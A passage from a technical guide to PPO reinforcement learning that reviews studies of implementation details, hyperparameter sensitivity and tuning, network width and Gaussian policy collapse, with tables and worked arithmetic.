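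The two studies differ more on annealing. Andrychowicz and colleagues found that it gave only small gains, except on Ant, a four-legged walker, where the gain was 15%. They scored agents by average return over all of training, whereas Engstrom and colleagues used final reward. This difference could explain much of the disagreement, because annealing has most of its effect late in a run.

### Comparing PPO and TRPO fairly

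PPO's reputation rests partly on outperforming TRPO, but the usual comparison changes both the algorithm and the implementation details. Engstrom and colleagues separated the two effects by also testing PPO without those details and TRPO with them, training at least 80 agents for each estimate.

| | Walker2d | Hopper | Humanoid |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO with the details | 3,292 | 2,513 | 806 |
| PPO without | 2,735 | 2,142 | 674 |
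| TRPO with the details | 3,050 | 2,466 | 1,030 |
| TRPO without | 2,791 | 2,043 | 586 |
| Algorithmic improvement | 242 | 99 | 224 |
| Code-level improvement | 557 | 421 | 444 |

Despite their names, the "average algorithmic improvement" and the "average code-level improvement" are both maxima. The first is the larger of two gaps between PPO and TRPO, one measured when both have the details and the other when neither does. On Hopper these gaps are 47 and 99, so the measure is 99. The second is the larger of the gains that PPO and TRPO get from the details. On Hopper, PPO gains 371 and TRPO gains about 421 (423 if calculated from the rounded scores in the table).

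On all three tasks, the implementation details had the larger effect by these measures. Baselines' PPO and plain TRPO differ by 470 points on Hopper, but nearly all of that gap disappears when TRPO uses the same details.

The result on Humanoid is more complicated than the maxima suggest. The details added 444 points to TRPO but only 132 to PPO, and with them TRPO beat PPO by 224. Someone already using PPO with the details would therefore have gained more by switching to TRPO than they had gained from the details. However, TRPO was better tuned, because the researchers searched for its best combination of details but gave PPO the standard set.

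### PPO without clipping

Engstrom and colleagues also removed the clipping from PPO's objective and searched for the implementation details that worked best without it. This version scored 2,867 on Walker2d, 2,371 on Hopper and 831 on Humanoid. On every task, it did better than PPO with clipping but without the implementation details. It roughly matched full PPO on Hopper and Humanoid, and was clearly worse on Walker2d.

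The search yielded much lower policy learning rates without clipping. On Hopper the rate was 0.00006, compared with 0.0003 for full PPO, and on the other two tasks it was 5.5 and 7.5 times lower. Smaller steps may have substituted for clipping, which did not keep the probability ratio inside its interval in these experiments anyway.

Andrychowicz and colleagues got more favourable results for PPO's objective, which did best on four of five tasks and beat the plain policy gradient on all five. But their plain policy gradient lacked both the clip and the probability ratio, which corrects for the data having come from an older policy. Engstrom and colleagues had removed only the clip. Together, the results suggest that making several passes over a batch requires some limit on how far the policy moves, and that clipping is a convenient way to provide it but not the only one.

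### How often the critic trains

The number of gradient steps the critic takes on each batch is easy to overlook. *Improving Value Estimation Critically Enhances Vanilla Policy Gradient* (Wang, Zhang and Gao, 2025) reports the default for TRPO in four libraries: 5 in Baselines, 10 in Stable-Baselines3, 20 in Tianshou and 80 in Spinning Up, OpenAI's teaching code.

A further experiment used a plain policy gradient, essentially A2C with batches of 2,048 environment steps. The actor took one gradient step per batch, while the number of critic steps varied. With one critic step, the method did much worse than PPO. With 50 or more, it matched PPO on HalfCheetah, Hopper and Walker, and beat it on Ant and Humanoid. An A2C agent that fails where PPO succeeds may therefore have an undertrained critic.

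The comparison is somewhat unfair to PPO, which ran here without reward scaling, annealing or rescaled advantages. Its default minibatch size also worked poorly on Ant and Humanoid, where it did much better with larger minibatches and fewer epochs.

The experiments also help to explain why reward scaling works. Scaling improved the plain policy gradient when the critic took 1 or 10 steps per batch, but made no significant difference when it took 100. This fits the CartPole arithmetic, since scaling keeps the critic's targets from moving far, which matters less if the critic trains enough to follow them.

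When Wang and colleagues trained PPO on Hopper using the whole batch of 2,048 timesteps for each gradient step, instead of minibatches of 64, it never found a good policy. They still ran 10 epochs per batch, but the networks took 10 gradient steps instead of 320.

### Thirty-seven details, and differences outside the algorithm

*The 37 Implementation Details of Proximal Policy Optimization* (2022), a post on the ICLR Blog Track by Huang, Dossa and colleagues, lists using the whole batch for each update as a common mistake. The post describes the details a programmer has to match to reproduce OpenAI's results. Thirteen apply to every task, nine to Atari, nine to continuous actions, five to networks with memory, and one to actions made up of several discrete choices.

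Huang, Dossa and colleagues first had to decide which version of OpenAI's code to reproduce. On the Atari game Breakout, the 2017 paper reported a score of 274.8, and the documentation for a 2018 version reported 114. They got 409 when they ran the January 2020 version, which they took as the official one.

Some of the details are tiny. The Adam optimiser adds a small constant to a denominator to avoid dividing by zero. OpenAI's PPO code sets this constant to 0.00001, a thousand times the default in PyTorch, a common neural-network library. Leaving out other details can stop training at the first step. For example, the code divides Atari pixel values, which range from 0 to 255, by 255. In an experiment without this scaling, the first update changed the policy so much that the KL divergence between the old and new policies exploded.

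Several details are in the code that wraps the environment, so two libraries may train on different tasks under the same name. The official Atari set-up ends the episode for the agent when it loses a life, and replaces every reward with its sign (+1, 0 or −1).

Implementations also differ in how they handle time limits. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) distinguishes termination, where the task itself ends, from truncation, where a time limit cuts it short. When the pole falls in CartPole, no more reward can follow. But when the episode stops at 500 steps with the pole upright, balancing could have continued, and the discounted value of the next state is about 100. Code that treats the time limit as termination sets this value to 0, so the critic's target for the last step can be 1 instead of 100. The critic's input doesn't include the elapsed time, so it gets contradictory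 targets for states that look alike.

OpenAI's code contains this mistake, and Huang, Dossa and colleagues kept it to reproduce that code exactly. Andrychowicz and colleagues found that correcting it made no difference on MuJoCo tasks with a limit of 1,000 steps. With shorter limits, more of the data is close to a cut-off, so the error could matter more.

A time limit also explained some of the differences Hundal and colleagues found between libraries. Their three good libraries performed similarly overall but differed significantly on nine games. Baselines allowed episodes to run past 108,000 frames, while the other two ended them at that point. With the same limit, Baselines' score on Atlantis fell from about 2.1 million to 850,000, close to the others, and the differences on Double Dunk and Tennis also disappeared. Differences in how the libraries clip and average gradients did not account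 for the gaps.

Six games still differed. With 56 tests at the 5% level, about three would show a difference by chance, so some of these may not be real. The difference on Chopper Command almost certainly is real, since Stable-Baselines3 and CleanRL scored 5,519 and 6,057 while Baselines scored 914. Stable-Baselines3 and CleanRL developers suggested that time limits and value clipping might cause the remaining gaps.

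Tianshou's developers traced its poor results to a misleading example in their repository, so users who copied the example would have had the same trouble. Nobody has explained RLlib's results, and the researchers may have misconfigured it.

### Are the details part of the algorithm?

A defender of PPO can reply that nobody has to run it without these details. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) takes this view, saying that "the implementation is part of the algorithm". This is reasonable for someone who wants a high score, and it means that comparisons should be between complete programs.

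If PPO means the objective plus dozens of details, knowing that PPO failed on an environment does not help much with diagnosing the failure, because any of them could be the cause. Rao, Aljalbout and colleagues (2020), in *How to Make Deep RL Work in Practice*, trained PPO on six tasks from the DeepMind Control Suite with ten seeds each. On some tasks it learned nothing unless they added both annealing and advantage normalisation, which rescales the advantages to mean 0 and variance 1. A programmer who worked only from the equations could easily omit both and conclude that PPO cannot learn these tasks.

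Even this result may not carry over to other code. Andrychowicz and colleagues found that normalising advantages in each minibatch made little difference. Rao and colleagues used an entropy bonus with a weight of 0.1, whereas the standard MuJoCo settings include none. Rescaling the advantages changes how strongly the bonus counts relative to the reward, so the importance of normalisation may depend on the bonus's weight.

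Some details also change the objective the agent optimises. If Atari rewards are reduced to their signs, a 1,000-point bonus counts the same as a 10-point one. An agent can therefore maximise its training reward and still plateau far below the best game score.

### Checking an implementation

Before trying a new environment, it makes sense to reproduce a published score on a known one. Henderson and colleagues recommend this for any new implementation of an existing algorithm. The known environment should resemble the intended task and not be too easy. In experiments by Hundal and colleagues, Tianshou's agents solved Pong but failed on most other games. Huang, Dossa and colleagues suggest Breakout as the test for Atari, and a faithful PPO should score about 400 on it.

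For robot tasks, scores are comparable only if the environment version and the length of training also match. Published PPO scores on HalfCheetah range from about 1,700 to 9,664, but the highest came from a run of 44 million steps, while many of the others came from runs of one to three million.

If the score is too low, a few cheap checks can locate the fault:

- In the first minibatch after each rollout, every probability ratio should be exactly 1, because the policy has not changed yet. Any other value means that the program is computing the probabilities wrongly.
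- The KL divergence between the old and new policy usually stays below 0.02. Much higher values suggest a bug that makes the policy change too fast.
- With the same seed, the new program and a trusted one should produce the same observations, actions and predicted values. The first number that differs shows where to look.

Once the code reproduces the known score, it can run on the new environment with nothing else changed. If it fails there, a bug in the basic algorithm is less likely, and the next step is to change one detail at a time. Andrychowicz and colleagues warn that this can mislead when choices interact, as the learning rate and minibatch size do. Engstrom and colleagues partly addressed this problem by tuning the learning rate separately for each combination of details.

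The number of runs limits how small an effect such tests can detect. Engstrom and colleagues' confidence intervals for PPO on Hopper imply a standard deviation of roughly 580 points between agents. By the usual power calculation, detecting the 371 points that PPO gained from all the details together would take about 40 runs with them and 40 without. A single detail probably contributes less, so detecting its effect would take more runs. Five runs of each version are enough only for a drastic effect, such as agents that learn nothing unless the pixel values are divided by 255.

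## Setting hyperparameters, and how far one setting carries to another environment

A correct implementation can still fail on a new environment because its hyperparameters suit a different one. *Continual Reinforcement Learning for Cyber-Physical Systems* (2025) describes a PPO agent that learned to park a car. The settings that worked for perpendicular parking also worked for diagonal parking, but not for parallel parking, where the agent did equally well only with a different learning rate, more experience per update, larger minibatches and longer training. All of these changed together, so it is unclear which one mattered, and parallel parking may simply take longer to learn.

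By one count, PPO has 24 hyperparameters, not including those of the network. Trying every combination of three values for each would take about 282 billion runs. Anyone training an agent therefore has to leave most settings unchanged, and needs to know which ones are safe to carry over from another environment.

### A measure of sensitivity

That count comes from Adkins, Bowling and White (2024), in *A Method for Evaluating Hyperparameter Sensitivity in Reinforcement Learning*, who also propose a way to measure how much an algorithm depends on separate tuning for each environment. They first put all environments on one scale. If p(e,h) is the average return over the whole of training on environment e with setting h, the rescaled score is

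Γ(e,h) = (p(e,h) − p₅(e)) / (p₉₅(e) − p₅(e))

where p₅ and p₉₅ are the 5th and 95th percentiles of all results on that environment. Without this step, tasks with large returns would decide every comparison. In their experiments the best PPO setting averaged 2,312 on HalfCheetah and 33 on Swimmer, a jointed body that has to swim forward.

The sensitivity is the average score when each environment gets its own best setting, minus the score of the best single setting for all of them:

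Φ = averageₑ [ maxₕ Γ(e,h) ] − maxₕ [ averageₑ Γ(e,h) ]

Suppose there are three settings and two environments:

| Setting | Environment 1 | Environment 2 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.95 | 0.30 | 0.625 |
| B | 0.70 | 0.75 | 0.725 |
| C | 0.40 | 0.95 | 0.675 |

With separate tuning, environment 1 gets A and environment 2 gets C, for an average of 0.95. The best single setting for both is B, which averages 0.725, so the sensitivity is 0.95 − 0.725 = 0.225. Someone who tuned on only one environment would never pick B, because it is not the best setting on either.

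An algorithm with a low sensitivity Φ can still be hard to tune. If one setting scored 0.95 on both environments and every other setting scored 0, Φ would be zero, but finding that setting the first time could take a long search. Φ measures how well a good setting carries over, not how rare good settings are. It also depends on the choice of environments, so adding several easy ones, on which every setting does well, can make an algorithm look less sensitive.

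### Four settings on five robot tasks

Adkins and colleagues tested five values for each of four PPO hyperparameters: the actor's learning rate, the critic's learning rate, the weight of the entropy bonus, and λ. They trained plain PPO and six variants with each of the 625 resulting settings, using 200 seeds on each of five Brax tasks. The total was over 4.3 million runs of three million steps each.

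One setting came near the top on HalfCheetah and did poorly on Swimmer. Another was in the top quarter on both, so a reasonable compromise existed for that pair. These were the best settings for plain PPO on each task:

| Task | λ | Entropy weight | Actor's learning rate | Critic's learning rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 0.7 | 0.01 | 0.0001 | 0.001 |
| HalfCheetah | 0.5 | 0.01 | 0.0001 | 0.001 |
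| Hopper | 0.9 | 0.001 | 0.00001 | 0.001 |
| Swimmer | 0.9 | 0.001 | 0.0001 | 0.0001 |
| Walker2d | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.0001 | 0.001 |

Each learning rate has the same best value on four of the five tasks, while the best entropy weight varies by a factor of 100. A good learning rate mostly carries over between similar tasks, though a bad one can ruin any run. Neighbouring learning rates on the grid differ by a factor of ten, so smaller differences in the best value would not show up.

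The entropy weight may vary partly because the researchers left out reward scaling and observation normalisation to isolate the variants. Without reward scaling, the same weight can have a strong effect on a task with small rewards and a negligible effect on one with large rewards.

### How many settings need tuning

Two algorithms can have the same sensitivity even if one needs a single hyperparameter adjusted for each environment and the other needs a dozen. Adkins and colleagues therefore add a second measure, effective hyperparameter dimensionality. It is the smallest number of hyperparameters that must be tuned separately for each environment for the average score to reach 95% of its value under full tuning. The other hyperparameters keep their values from the best single setting for all environments.

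In the example above, full tuning gives a score of 0.95, so the target is about 0.90. If adjusting λ alone raised the average from 0.725 to 0.85, and adjusting both λ and the entropy weight raised it to 0.91, two hyperparameters would need adjusting to reach the target.

For plain PPO, the most useful hyperparameter to tune alone was λ. The best pair was λ and the entropy weight, and the best three added the critic's learning rate. The actor's learning rate came last, which is consistent with the table of best settings. Some variants gained little after the third hyperparameter, while others kept improving with each one.

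These scores leave out some failures. Some runs near the ends of the ranges diverged, meaning that their numerical values grew out of control. Adkins and colleagues discarded any setting for which more than 10% of the runs diverged, and averaged the others over the runs that did not. A setting with 20 diverged runs out of 200 would therefore be kept and scored on the other 180. If those averaged 1,000, the reported score would be 1,000, whereas counting each diverged run as zero would give 900. The rule keeps a few diverged runs from dominating an average, but measuring how often training fails requires counting them.

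### Normalisation raised scores and sensitivity

Programmers often normalise in the hope that one setting will suit more environments, since the same learning rate should work wherever the network receives numbers of similar size. In the experiments by Adkins and colleagues, however, none of the six variants both raised the tuned score and lowered sensitivity to hyperparameters.

All three ways of rescaling the advantages raised both the tuned score and the sensitivity. The score rose by more than the sensitivity with the usual normalisation in each minibatch, but by less with the other two methods, which divide the advantages by the spread of recent returns. Compressing the critic's targets with a logarithm lowered the score. Normalising the observations may have reduced the sensitivity slightly, but the confidence intervals are too wide to be sure.

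The extra sensitivity arises because the best settings differ more between environments with minibatch normalisation. The best critic learning rate on Swimmer was then 0.00001, a hundredth of the best rate on HalfCheetah, whereas the two rates differed only by a factor of ten without normalisation. Normalisation raised the average return on Swimmer from 33 to 41, but someone who adds it and keeps the old settings may miss that gain.

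Leaving out any one of the five tasks mostly did not change how the variants compared with plain PPO. However, all five require a simulated body to move forward. Returns may differ much more in scale among other tasks, and normalisation should help most there.

### Defaults that worked on five tasks

The study by Andrychowicz and colleagues is much broader, covering more than 50 choices, and gives more support to fixed defaults. When the researchers set every choice at random, almost no agents learned, because a single bad value can stop training. They therefore sorted the choices into eight groups, such as advantage estimation or normalisation. In each experiment they randomised one group and the learning rate, and kept the other choices close to OpenAI's defaults.

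To judge one value of a choice, such as λ = 0.9, they reported the 95th percentile of the scores from all settings that included it. This is roughly the score of the best of 20 random settings. (The chance that at least one of 20 lands in the top 5% is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%.) The 95th percentile shows how well a value can do when someone tunes the other choices in its group to suit it.

Some choices had large effects on most tasks:

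- The starting policy mattered more than the researchers had expected, and they recommend making the weights in its last layer 100 times smaller.
- Observation normalisation was crucial on every task except Hopper.
- Normalising the critic's targets was crucial on HalfCheetah and Humanoid, helped a little on Hopper and Ant, and clearly hurt on Walker2d. The researchers suspect that it changes how fast the critic learns.
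- The discount factor and the learning rate both had strong effects, and so did the size of the rollout batch.

Four defaults did reasonably well on all five tasks: a learning rate of 0.0003 with the Adam optimiser, γ = 0.99, λ = 0.9, and a clipping range ε of 0.2 to 0.3. The learning rate agrees with the results of Adkins and colleagues, as it lies about halfway, on a logarithmic scale, between the rates that usually worked best for their actor and critic. The entropy bonus clearly helped only on HalfCheetah. The researchers suggest that the careful starting policy already explored enough.

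Even so, this does not show that one complete setting is close to the best on all five tasks. The 95th percentile on each task depends on whichever other choices worked well there, so λ = 0.9 may have succeeded on Ant with one set of choices and on Walker2d with another. This also explains how λ = 0.9 can be a good default here even though Adkins and colleagues found lower values best on two tasks. Andrychowicz and colleagues expect modest gains from tuning λ for each environment, and they advise always tuning the discount factor.

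Their scoring also hides unreliable settings, because each setting's score is the median of three seeds and one failed run does not affect it much. A setting that fails a third of the time would still get its score from a successful run in 74% of cases.

### When the defaults are enough

PPO has performed well on Atari with fixed settings, and neither Schulman and colleagues nor Hundal and colleagues tuned it for each game. Some hyperparameters also matter much less than people often assume. In *Delightful Policy Gradient*, Osband (2026) varied PPO's clipping range ε from 0.01 to 100 on cartpole swing-up, where the agent must swing a pole upright and balance it. No value clearly beat the default of 0.2. At ε = 100, the probability ratio can reach 101 before clipping has any effect, so PPO did about as well on this task with almost no clipping.

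Osband's PPO differs from the standard algorithm because its critic learned from a large store of old experience. How much the clip matters also depends on how far the policy moves on each batch, which depends on the number of epochs and the batch size. With the default clip, the same program collapsed on the harder task of making a humanoid run. The flat sweep is good evidence that ε needs no tuning on cartpole swing-up with this program, but it is little evidence about other tasks.

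In *Hyperparameters in Reinforcement Learning and How To Tune Them*, Eimer, Lindauer and Raileanu (2023) varied 11 of PPO's hyperparameters, with five seeds per setting. They found that whether PPO succeeded or failed on the Brax version of Ant could depend on the clipping range. One or two hyperparameters accounted for most of the variation on each environment, but these differed between environments: the learning rate on Acrobot (a two-part pendulum that has to swing its tip above a line), the clipping range on Pendulum, and λ on small grid mazes.

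The most important hyperparameter can also change with what the agent observes. In *Learning Robust Penetration Testing Policies under Partial Observability* (2025), PPO agents learned to attack simulated computer networks that they could only partly observe. Over 250 trials, the entropy weight was the most important hyperparameter for plain PPO, but it mattered far less when the agent also received its recent observations or a summary of what it had seen.

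Studies that tune each task separately often end up with very different values. *Enhancing Tactile-based Reinforcement Learning for Robotic Control* (2025) ran a search of 20 trials for every combination of task and method. The chosen learning rates for PPO ranged from about 0.00001 on one task to 0.0003 on another, a factor of 30. On a third task, giving the agent touch sensors doubled the chosen rate. Some of this spread is probably luck, because the results depended strongly on the seed, and a search with 20 noisy trials can easily produce a value no better than its neighbours.

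Defaults are therefore a good first attempt when the new environment resembles the ones they come from. A failed run with default settings is only weak evidence that PPO cannot learn the environment.

### Tuning that fits the seeds

A search for better settings tends to overestimate the best one, because it keeps the highest of many noisy scores, and that score often reflects luck as well as a good setting. Suppose that 20 settings are equally good and their scores vary between seeds with standard deviation σ. With one run each, the best of the 20 scores will on average be about 1.9σ too high. Averaging three runs per setting reduces this error to 1.1σ, and averaging ten reduces it to 0.6σ. On Hopper, where σ was roughly 580 points in the experiments by Engstrom and colleagues, a search with one run per setting would on average show an improvement of nearly 1,100 points when there was none.

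Eimer and colleagues measured this effect by tuning PPO on Acrobot and then retraining with the chosen setting on ten new seeds. They compared random search with DEHB, a program that tries many settings in short runs and continues only the most promising. Each search could use the equivalent of ten full training runs. The scores below are the number of steps the agent needed to reach the goal, so lower is better, and 500 means it never reached it.

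| Seeds per setting in the search | DEHB, tuning seeds | DEHB, new seeds | Random search, tuning seeds | Random search, new seeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 71 | 341 | 78 | 137 |
| 3 | 76 | 381 | 88 | 99 |
| 5 | 79 | 465 | 89 | 117 |
| 10 | 156 | 465 | 108 | 100 |

The settings DEHB chose scored very well during the search but mostly failed on new seeds. Random search's scores dropped much less. This is probably because DEHB tries more settings on the same budget, so it is more likely to find one that scores well by luck. Using more seeds per setting helped random search but did not fix the problem for DEHB. Each figure averages only five searches, and the spread is wide (341 ± 183 in the first row), so the exact order of the rows means little. However, the gap between scores on tuning seeds and new seeds is much too large to be noise.

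The same mistake occurs outside reinforcement learning. *Pitfalls and Best Practices in Algorithm Configuration* (2017) shows this with a program for logic puzzles. The program was tuned and tested on the same single puzzle, with only the random seeds changed. The paper recommends tuning across many seeds, because new seeds take no effort to produce.

Tuning is still worth doing if the chosen settings are tested on seeds that weren't used to tune them. On Brax, Eimer and colleagues gave DEHB a budget of 16 or 64 runs to tune PPO and tested the results on ten new seeds. With either budget, DEHB ranked ahead of the hand-tuned settings. They also found that scores mostly changed smoothly with each hyperparameter, so values near a good one should also score well, and an isolated high score is more likely to be luck.

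Some current practice makes the problem worse. *When are LLMs Sufficient Policy Optimizers for Sequential RL Tasks?* (2026) tries 81 settings for its PPO baseline on each environment, with three seeds, which is more tuning than most baselines get. But it ranks the settings by each run's peak return, which ignores any later collapse.

### Choosing one setting for several environments

Tuning every environment separately multiplies both the cost and the opportunities for luck. Patterson, Neumann and colleagues (2024), in *The Cross-environment Hyperparameter Setting Benchmark for Reinforcement Learning*, propose choosing a single setting for a whole group. Their procedure has four steps:

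1. Run every setting on every environment a few times, for example with three seeds.
2. Convert each score into the share of all results on that environment that it beats.
3. Pick the setting with the highest average over the environments.
4. Train that setting again many times on each environment, and report only those results.

They tested the procedure on four agents that learn action values, not on PPO or A2C. They ran every setting 250 times in six small environments and used these runs to simulate 10,000 studies. When the agents were tuned separately for each environment with three runs per setting, the ranking of the four agents was wrong in 47% of the simulated studies on Acrobot and 7% on CartPole. With 30 runs per setting, the ranking on Acrobot was still wrong in 22% of them. With a single setting for all six environments, three tuning runs were enough to get the overall ranking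 right in every simulated study.

Agents perform worse with a single hyperparameter setting for all environments than with separate tuning for each. In some of the simulated studies, an agent's average score fell by almost 0.4 on a scale from 0 to 1. One agent that looked reliable with separate tuning did worse than random actions on two environments, because the setting that was best overall worked poorly on those two. Testing with a single setting is useful because separate tuning would have hidden this failure.

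Tuning on a few environments and applying the result to the rest takes less compute, and researchers often do this on Atari. When Patterson and colleagues tuned on two of the six environments, the ranking of the agents depended heavily on which two they picked, even with 100 runs per setting.

The largest study comparing good default hyperparameters with full tuning found that the defaults gave about half the benefit of tuning. It covers algorithms other than PPO and advantage actor-critic, so it serves only as a comparison. Omi, Bae and colleagues (2026), in *JumpStart Your Policy Learning with Lessons from 160,000 Training Runs*, trained agents on fixed data sets, by imitation or by offline reinforcement learning, in which the agent never collects data of its own. To build new defaults, they pooled the best 10% of trials from each environment and took the median value of each hyperparameter.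 On 25 environments not used to build these defaults, the average score was 0.47 with the old defaults, 0.70 with the new ones, which needed no further tuning, and 0.93 with full tuning.

Omi and colleagues also found that most of the improvement from tuning on robot tasks came in the first 25 to 50 trials. They found that the most important hyperparameter often changed from one data set to the next, much as it does for PPO. It is not yet known whether the median method works as well for PPO. A PPO agent with poor settings also collects poor data, so a moderately bad default could hurt its performance more.

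### A tuning procedure

Tuning should begin with defining success and running the defaults on about five seeds. If every run succeeds, the defaults can go straight to the final test without a search. Otherwise, the search can use the ranges below, which cover most of the best values in the PPO studies above. The ranges for γ and the rollout batch are rules of thumb.

| Setting | Start | Range to search |
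|---|---|---|
| Learning rate | 0.0003 | 0.00001 to 0.003, on a logarithmic scale |
| Discount factor γ | 0.99 | 0.95 to 0.999 |
| λ | 0.9 or 0.95 | 0.3 to 0.98 |
| Entropy weight | 0 for robots, 0.01 for discrete actions | 0, or 0.0001 to 0.1 on a logarithmic scale |
| Clipping range ε | 0.2 | 0.1 to 0.5 |
| Rollout batch | 2,048 steps | half to eight times as many |

The learning rate is the first hyperparameter to tune, because a wrong value can stop all learning and hide the effect of every other setting. On Acrobot, Eimer and colleagues scored as well by tuning it alone as by tuning all 11 hyperparameters. The discount factor is the next to tune. Rewards further away than about 1/(1 − γ) steps count for little, which is 20 steps at γ = 0.95 and 1,000 at γ = 0.999, so the length of the task is a guide to which values to try. Changing γ also changes the discounted return, so different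 values have to be compared by undiscounted return. Observation normalisation should be on from the start, and it is worth training both with and without normalisation of the critic's targets.

If the learning rate and the discount factor are not enough, the search can proceed in three stages:

1. Draw about 30 settings at random from the ranges and train each with three seeds. Thirty draws have a 96% chance of including one from the best tenth. A grid is wasteful here, because three values for each of the six settings already make 729 combinations. If the best settings sit at the end of a range, widen it.
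2. Train the best five again with ten new seeds each, and choose between them on these runs alone. *Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning* recommends a second stage of this kind over a single sweep or tuning by hand.
3. Train the winner with at least 20 further seeds, and report only those runs.

This takes 90, 50 and 20 runs, or 160 in all. Dropping poor settings early can save computation, since Eimer and colleagues found that good settings usually learn quickly, but it also discards any setting that starts slowly and ends well. If the learning rate anneals, the short runs should use the full run's schedule.

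The best hyperparameter setting depends on the goal. Patterson and colleagues trained DQN, an agent that learns action values, on CartPole with several learning rates. A rate of about 0.001 gave the best single runs, 0.002 gave the best average, and 0.008 gave the fewest disastrous runs. The rate near 0.001 suits someone who needs a single good agent, while 0.008 suits someone who needs training to work every time.

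If all 20 final runs succeed, the failure rate is probably below 14%. If several fail and the search resumes, those 20 seeds become tuning seeds, and the next final test needs new ones.

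## Choosing the network and the action distribution

Settings that work well for one network can fail completely for a larger one. Henderson and colleagues trained PPO on Hopper for two million steps, using a policy network with two hidden layers of 64 units each, and got an average return of 2,790. When they changed the layers to 400 and 300 units and kept every other setting, the average fell to 61. They also varied the critic's network separately:

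| Hidden layers | Policy network, Hopper | Policy network, HalfCheetah | Critic, Hopper | Critic, HalfCheetah |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 64, 64 | 2,790 | 2,201 | 2,790 | 2,201 |
| 100, 50, 25 | 2,592 | 1,314 | 2,969 | 1,807 |
| 400, 300 | 61 | −1,180 | 2,704 | 1,523 |

Each figure averages only five seeds, so the smaller differences may be chance, but the collapse with the larger policy network is far too big to be chance. The larger critic did little harm on Hopper, which suggests that the problem lay in the policy's updates. Henderson and colleagues found that the KL divergence of an update was on average 33.52 times as high with the larger policy network.

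TRPO caps the KL divergence of each update. With the TRPO code from the same library, the larger policy network scored 2,909 on Hopper and the smaller one scored 2,828, so the larger network could learn the task when the algorithm limited the updates directly.

### Why a wider network changes the policy more

Suppose the last hidden layer has n units with activations hᵢ, and the network's output is the sum of wᵢhᵢ. The Adam optimiser divides each gradient by a running measure of its size, so each weight moves by roughly the learning rate η, whether its gradient is large or small. If every weight moves in the direction that raises the output, the output changes by

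η (|h₁| + |h₂| + … + |hₙ|)

With a learning rate of η = 0.0003 and activations of size 0.5, one step changes the output by about 0.01 for a layer of 64 units and by 0.045 for a layer of 300, which is 4.7 times as much.

On Hopper, the network outputs the mean of a Gaussian from which the agent draws its action. If the mean shifts by Δ and the standard deviation σ stays the same, the KL divergence is Δ²/(2σ²), so a shift 4.7 times as large gives a KL divergence 22 times as high. This rough estimate covers only the last layer. The earlier layer also widened, from 64 to 400 units, so the measured factor of 33.52 is plausible. For a single action dimension, a KL divergence of 0.01 corresponds to moving the mean by 0.14 standard deviations, and one 33.52 times as high corresponds to moving it by 0.82.

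The update also changes the policy in states outside the minibatch. Tang and Berseth (2024), in *Improving Deep Reinforcement Learning by Reducing the Chain Effect*, call this churn. To a first approximation, an update on state s changes the output in another state s̄ in proportion to

k(s̄, s) = ∇f(s̄) · ∇f(s)

where f is the network's output and the gradients are with respect to its weights. The last layer contributes the sum of hᵢ(s̄)hᵢ(s), which has one term per unit and therefore tends to grow with width. Clipping does nothing about a change in s̄ until a later minibatch includes that state.

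Henderson and colleagues suggest retuning the learning rate or the clipping range for a larger network. Retuning the learning rate is more direct, because clipping does not limit the size of a gradient step. By the estimate above, going from 64 to 300 units would require dividing the rate by 4.7, from 0.0003 to about 0.00006. When Tang and Berseth made PPO's networks 2 to 16 times wider, performance degraded severely. Dividing the learning rate by the widening factor, or by its square root, helped only partly.

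*A Proof of Learning Rate Transfer under μP* (Hayou, 2025) shows that the best learning rate moves towards zero as a network with the usual initialisation gets wider. Under μP, which scales the initial weights and learning rates with width, the best rate approaches a constant above zero, so a rate tuned on a small network can carry over to a large one. The proof covers linear networks and does not address the changing data of reinforcement learning. For PPO, it is therefore safer to log the KL divergence of each update and lower the learning rate until the divergence returns to the range that worked for the smaller network.

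### Activation functions

The hyperbolic tangent, the default activation function here, flattens out for large inputs. ReLU replaces negative inputs with zero, and leaky ReLU multiplies them by a small constant. A ReLU unit passes back no gradient while its input is negative, so it stops learning if its input is always negative.

| Activation | Policy network, Hopper | Policy network, HalfCheetah | Critic, Hopper | Critic, HalfCheetah |
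|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hyperbolic tangent | 2,790 | 2,201 | 2,790 | 2,201 |
| ReLU | 2,695 | 2,971 | 2,687 | 1,288 |
| Leaky ReLU | 2,587 | 2,895 | 2,748 | 1,227 |

In these PPO results from Henderson and colleagues, the choice of activation function hardly mattered on Hopper. On HalfCheetah, ReLU in the policy network raised the average by 770 points, while ReLU in the critic lowered it by 913. The standard errors in the HalfCheetah policy column are above 300 points, so with five seeds the gain could be due to chance. Different activation functions are worth trying on a new environment, separately for the actor and the critic. In these results, though, changing the activation function never made a working agent learn nothing, as enlarging the policy network did.

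### When a Gaussian policy becomes too certain

With continuous actions, the usual policy network outputs a mean μ for each action dimension, and the agent draws its action from a Gaussian with that mean and a learned standard deviation σ. The log-probability of an action is

log π(a|s) = −(a − μ)²/(2σ²) − log σ − ½ log 2π

and its gradient with respect to the mean is

(a − μ)/σ²

An action one standard deviation above the mean has a − μ = σ, so the gradient is 1/σ. It is 1 when σ = 1 and 100 when σ = 0.01. As training reduces σ, the policy covers a narrower range of actions and the gradient grows.

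The table shows one plain gradient step on the mean itself, with a learning rate of 0.0003 and an advantage of 1:

| σ | Gradient | Shift of the mean | Shift in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.0003 | 0.0003 |
| 0.1 | 10 | 0.003 | 0.03 |
| 0.01 | 100 | 0.03 | 3 |

At σ = 0.01, a single sample moves the policy so far that it will almost never again choose the actions that used to be most likely. Clipping cannot prevent this on the first gradient step after a rollout, because every probability ratio is still 1.

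*Policy Search by Target Distribution Learning for Continuous Control* (Zhang, Li and Li, 2020) tests PPO on a very simple task in which each episode lasts one step. The agent observes a random number between 0 and 1 that is irrelevant to the task, picks an action a, and receives a reward of −a². The best policy always picks 0. Over 100 runs, PPO typically approached this policy, then oscillated and diverged.

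The researchers tried three common remedies and tuned each with a grid search:

- A smaller clipping range delayed the instability but did not prevent it.
- A lower limit on the variance reduced the cost. A high limit damped the oscillation but raised the cost again.
- An entropy bonus steadied training but gave a worse final result.

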